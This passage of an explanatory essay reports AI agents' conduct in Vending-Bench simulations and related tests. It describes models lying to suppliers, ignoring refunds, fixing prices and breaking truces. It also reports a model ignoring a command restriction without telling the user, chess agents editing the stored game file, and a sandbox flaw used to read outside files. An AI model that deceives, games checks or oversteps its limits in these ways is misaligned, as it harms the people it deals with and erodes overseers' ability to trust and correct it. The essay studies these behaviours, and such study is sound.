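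In a second test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Customers almost always buy whatever is cheapest. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent knows that its rivals are AI systems but sees only human names, so it can't tell which models they are. The agents can also report one another to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), no one ever acted on these reports, and each received the same automatic reply that someone might or might not act on it.

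### Balances and conduct from February to July 2026

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 ended the simulated year with an average balance of $8,017, above the previous record of $5,478. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the model negotiated well, set good prices, built a network of suppliers and checked its notes to see which were reliable. It also found quirks in how the simulation generates sales and built its strategy around them, much as game-playing agents exploit the details of a game's rules.

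Some of its other methods were worse. In one exchange that Anthropic published, the agent considered whether to refund a customer $3.50. It decided to pay because the time needed to answer further emails was worth more than that, then reconsidered because it thought every dollar mattered. It was right about the time, because each action takes a good deal of simulated time. In another exchange, the agent told a competitor that it was coordinating with a third seller to charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water, and asked the competitor to charge similar prices.

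Opus 4.7 behaved in much the same way, but Opus 4.8, released in May, did not. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and the company found none of their other deceptive practices, such as lying about having paid refunds. It also earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine nearly empty, and in the Arena it refused to lower its Coke price, which was well above its competitors', even after sales stopped.

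Andon Labs suspects that a problem with memory caused these mistakes, most of which have nothing to do with honesty. On the highest setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before acting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much as on the "High" setting. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on the highest setting it had to replace its earlier records with summaries more than twice as often. On "High" it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

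Opus 4.8's honesty may have led it to pay suppliers more. Opus 4.7, which sometimes invented quotes from other suppliers, negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while citing real prices and refunding every customer, although it also joined price cartels.

The earlier conduct returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in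 4 of 12.

Claude Opus 5 then set a record in July with an average balance of $11,182 over five runs, less than a fifth of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could earn. TechFeed makes clear that Opus 5 had no competitors in these runs, although TechRepublic ties the $11,182 to the competitive test, the Arena. In the Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made about $3,200.

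The conduct that drew the most attention also occurred in the Arena. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke eleven truces with its competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once offered to end a price war while writing in its private reasoning that it would keep undercutting on the most profitable items. Another time, it abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week. It rejected one proposal for a minimum price because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, yet it also proposed that the sellers divide the products among themselves, which can violate the same law. It invented competing offers when haggling with suppliers, and it started a wholesale business that gave competitors discounts on condition that they followed its retail prices.

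| Model | Month in 2026 | Balance when running a machine alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | $8,017, then a record | Lied about refunds and coordinated prices |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Much lower than earlier Opus models | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Fable 5 | June | Lower than Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and started cartels |
| Opus 5 | July | $11,182, then a record | Lied to suppliers, ignored refund claims and broke truces |

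Misconduct did not guarantee a high balance. The two record-holders both behaved badly, but so did Fable 5, which earned less than Opus 4.7 when run alone and finished behind both competitors in the Arena.

### Whose money the score counts

The reports describe no agent that altered its recorded balance. The money in the accounts was real within the simulation, and the agents got part of it by deceiving customers and suppliers or by colluding with competitors. This is comparable to robbing the player in the ten-diamond world rather than tampering with the counter.

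Withholding a refund raises the agent's score for the same reason that taking the player's diamonds does. The score counts the agent's account but not the customer's, so the whole $3.50 appears as profit.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds come to about $109 a run, or 1.5% of a final balance of $7,400. If Opus 5 faced similar claims, a rule requiring it to pay every valid refund would have cost it very little. It ignored them anyway, and in one run it reasoned that this would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Like the maximiser that keeps building walls around its five diamonds, it pursued a gain even though the gain was small.

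The truces broke because of how the Arena's customers choose. In one episode, Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink that cost the sellers $1.50 for less than $2.15, then sold it at $2.14. Suppose there are two sellers and 100 customers, who all buy from the cheaper machine and split evenly if the prices are equal. The table gives the profits, with the first seller's listed first.

| | Second seller charges $2.15 | Second seller charges $2.14 |
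|---|---|---|
| First seller charges $2.15 | $32.50, $32.50 | $0, $64 |
| First seller charges $2.14 | $64, $0 | $32, $32 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Botworld. Undercutting is profitable again at $2.14, and if both sellers keep cutting their prices by a cent until they reach $1.51, each earns 50 cents. An agent maximising its balance therefore has reason to propose a truce and then undercut any sellers that keep it.

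How bad this is depends on whose interests an observer considers. To Kimi K3, a broken truce was a betrayal, but it benefited the customers, because a truce that all the sellers keep is a cartel and breaking it lowers the price of drinks. A count of broken truces measures how dishonest an agent was with its competitors, but an agent that kept every truce could have done the customers more harm.

### An instruction that invites it

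One objection to these results is that the agents did what the prompt asked. Anthropic says the prompt was unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimisation, and that it isn't certain how much the wording contributed. It still advises developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to focus entirely on one narrow measure of success. It doesn't expect such prompts to make more extreme deliberate misuse much easier.

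Online commenters disagreed about how a well-behaved model should respond to such an instruction. Some compared Vending-Bench to Diplomacy, a board game in which players win by making and breaking alliances. An honest person can play it without becoming dishonest, and the same might be true of a model. Others answered that Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game of deception, whereas the vending prompt doesn't mention lying. Many people would run the simulated machine honestly even if they knew that only their earnings counted. A careful assistant could also ask whether "what it takes" includes cheating customers, although an agent partway through a simulated year may have nobody to ask.

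The prompt can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because models behaved differently in the same simulation. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds. Andon Labs quotes the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing to collude and saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Fable 5, which lied and formed cartels, refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Mayer's imaginary planner had no such limits, because it considered only the test it was given. Language models add conditions that their instructions leave out, but not consistently, and a designer can't easily predict which ones a new model will add.

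TechRepublic recommends that companies add explicit limits to an instruction such as "maximise profit", including no false statements to suppliers, no coordination of prices and no refusal of valid refunds. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Such limits combine the counter goal with a set of conditions, but the list covers only what its author has thought of, as Johannes found when he kept amending his companion's goal. A language model may apply a rule to a case that its wording doesn't quite cover, but it may also look for a way round the wording, as Fable 5 did when it suggested that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

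### Knowing that it is a simulation

The agents may also have behaved as they did because they knew that nobody real would suffer. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were simulated. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin said that current models understand their own situation well, including whether they are in training or testing. Shevlin thought such scheming was less likely in the models that the public uses, because developers put them through many final stages of training and testing to reinforce good behaviour. Anthropic gave Opus 5 extensive training and testing of this kind, but the behaviour still appeared in a simulation.

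Knowing that it is in a simulation doesn't always make an agent behave worse. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the programmers might have built in, and declined one offer to fix prices because it was risky and probably against the rules. The company concluded that when the model refused to act unethically, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. Such an agent may behave well wherever it expects supervision, so its conduct in the Arena could depend heavily on whether the management ever responded to a report.

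An agent can also act against its own stated view of right and wrong. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later considered a price-fixing agreement with a competitor in the same run, noted that it would have plausible deniability, and went ahead. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not how much harm the act would do. Outright fraud is easier to detect than a quiet agreement on prices. The company warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

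Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, gives another reason why this behaviour matters even in a simulation. According to TechFeed, he points out that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably do the same. An agent that handles orders for a real company also sees its customers as text, so if it cheats only when it believes they are imaginary, it could cheat real customers by mistake.

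### Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives a very different impression of the model. The card is dated 24 July, the same day as the Arena round that TechFeed describes, and calls Opus 5 the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for its assessment, and its experts read hundreds of them. Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested and scored at least as well as recent models on measures of misleading the user.

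The two sets of findings can both be right, because they concern different situations. An agent that misleads its user deceives the person it works for, whereas the agent in Vending-Bench deceives other people to serve its user's stated goal. The Arena also combines a profit target with competitors and weak supervision, and Anthropic's audit had only limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the assessment, and the review listed this gap among the shortcomings. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to cover such settings in future.

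Anthropic found behaviour resembling what happened in the Arena when it monitored the model's use inside the company. Fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked showed attempts to get round restrictions. In one case, the model was instructed not to use a certain command to fetch web pages. Its reasoning included the rule and an argument that it couldn't really apply, and the model then used the command without telling the user. According to Anthropic, the model's aim in these cases was to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. That description would also fit a vending agent that ignores a refund claim to raise its owner's balance.

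A model's written reasoning also doesn't show everything it has taken into account. Opus 5 was less likely than several earlier models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic doesn't know why. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found cases where Opus 5 seemed to be aware of a grader without mentioning one. A vending transcript with no mention of a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the agent thought its customers were real.

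### Five runs and twelve runs

A single transcript is enough to show that a model can lie to a supplier under a given prompt. Estimating how often it lies takes many runs, and a simulated year is expensive to repeat. In the cartel comparison, 13 of the 24 runs ended in a cartel, 9 with Fable 5 and 4 with Opus 4.8. If the 13 cartels were distributed at random among the runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. This suggests that the two models differ but is too weak to establish it. Fable 5 had only five Arena runs, though it proposed every cartel in them.

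The reason for a difference between models can be as uncertain as its size. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs still found that Fable 5 sent messages about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate. Opus 4.8's balance changed a great deal with its reasoning effort, so a ranking of models can partly reflect the settings used. The published comparisons gave different models much the same instruction, so they show differences between models better than they show the effect of asking for a maximum. Measuring that effect would require running one model many times under several wordings, such as "maximise your balance", "earn at least $5,000" and "run an honest shop that covers its costs".

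Results also go out of date within weeks. A designer who expected Fable 5 in June to behave as well as Opus 4.8 had in May would have been wrong. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Designers have to test each new model to find out how it treats a counter goal.

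### A shop with real customers

Andon Labs has also put language models in charge of real vending machines. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the model to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

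The shop lost money, largely because the agent was too accommodating. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A trial at the Wall Street Journal went wrong in a similar way. According to Futurism, one agent ran a kiosk in the newspaper's offices while a second acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

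With a similar goal, the agents in the real shops gave too much away, while the later ones in the simulation gave too little. Too many other things differed to conclude that models treat real people better than simulated ones. Sonnet 3.7 was a much weaker model than Opus 4.6, and it was told to make profits without the line about doing what it takes. Its customers were also office workers who could argue with it over several days, and some of them enjoyed seeing what they could get. A later phase of Project Vend did better, but Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the models and the tools together, so the improvement can't be traced to any one cause.

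According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents decided what to stock and what to charge, and customers could send them requests through the messaging service Slack. A customer who doesn't get a refund from a real machine can complain to a person who is able to switch the agent off, a check that a simulation lacks. Running the same model with the same instructions in a simulation and on a real machine would show how much its conduct depends on whether the customers are real.

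### Keeping a quantity in range

The vending agents had a goal with no upper limit. BioBlue, a set of tests that Roland Pihlakas and colleagues described in 2025, includes goals that penalise excess. In some of the tests, a language model has to keep a level close to a target, as the body does with its temperature. In others, it has to keep several quantities in balance, or harvest a resource that regrows only if the model leaves enough of it.

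Maximising is the wrong strategy when the goal is to keep a level at a target. Suppose the target is 10, the current level is 8, and the penalty is the distance from the target. Consuming 2 units reduces the penalty to zero. Consuming 20 raises the level to 28 and the penalty to 18, far worse than the penalty of 2 for doing nothing.

The models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly interpreted the task correctly. Some then began to raise a quantity without limit, or concentrated on one and neglected the others, although nothing in the task rewarded this. In the formal arguments about caps and targets, an agent pursues whatever goal the designer writes, but these models stopped following a suitable goal in their instructions. A designer who replaces a maximum with a range therefore still has to check what the agent does late in a long run. Pihlakas and colleagues tested models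 that are now old, and newer ones may follow the goal for longer.

### A production score and set tasks in one world

The Factorio Learning Environment, which Jack Hopkins, Mart Bakler and Akbir Khan introduced in 2025, offers both kinds of goal in the same simulated world. A language model writes programs to play Factorio, a video game about building automated factories. In open play, the model must build the largest factory it can, and its production score increases with the value of what the factory makes. In the set tasks, it receives materials and must build a factory that makes a particular item at a required rate.

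The production score has no ceiling, so it can distinguish agents at any level of skill, and it gives credit for partial progress. The set tasks are stricter, because a model could build up a respectable score by making simple things in large quantities but couldn't pass a task requiring a complicated item unless every stage of production worked together. In the original experiments, models discovered some useful improvements in open play, such as electric drills, but failed to automate more complex products such as electronic circuits. A designer would have had trouble identifying this obstacle from the total score alone.

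The factory tasks are also easier to check than the building tasks that people judged in Minecraft, since a program can measure how many items a production line makes each minute. An agent has to make more things to raise its score, because there are no customers, suppliers or competitors to deceive. The same instruction to maximise can therefore be fairly harmless in one simulated world and lead to fraud in another.

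### Agents that weren't told to maximise

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) studied how language models treat a quantity they have not been told to increase. The study used a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents move around a grid gathering food. Each agent uses energy and dies when it runs out. It can gather more energy, share it, reproduce or attack another agent.

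When food was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. When it was very scarce, agents based on some of the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a deadly patch of poison. All of them complied when there was no poison, but compliance fell to as low as 33% when it was added, because many agents gave up the task to stay alive.

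This weakens the argument that a prompt to maximise is to blame whenever a language model hurts others over a resource. These agents had no such prompt, and the danger of running out was enough to make them harm others. The result also matters for world-state goals. "The treasure is back at the base" is a condition of the world, and the agents abandoned that goal to protect a quantity the instruction hadn't mentioned. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up such habits from the human writing they learn from. The agents may equally have recognised a familiar kind of survival game and played it in the usual way.

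### Changing the stored game

In a 2025 study, Palisade Research, an organisation that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to win against a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that held the game. Some models edited the file that stored the position so that their opponent was losing. Their goal, winning, was a condition rather than a quantity to maximise. It referred to the right thing, but the file was part of the world state, so the agents could reach the goal without playing chess.

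The vending agents work with a shopkeeper's tools, such as emails, orders and payments, which don't let them write a new figure into their account. Their record is therefore little evidence of what they would do if they could. Other tests give some reason for caution. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off part of a computer where it was supposed to work, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. An agent that can read files outside its sandbox may not be able to change them, but a designer who keeps the balance in a file on the same machine is relying on the agent not to try to change it.
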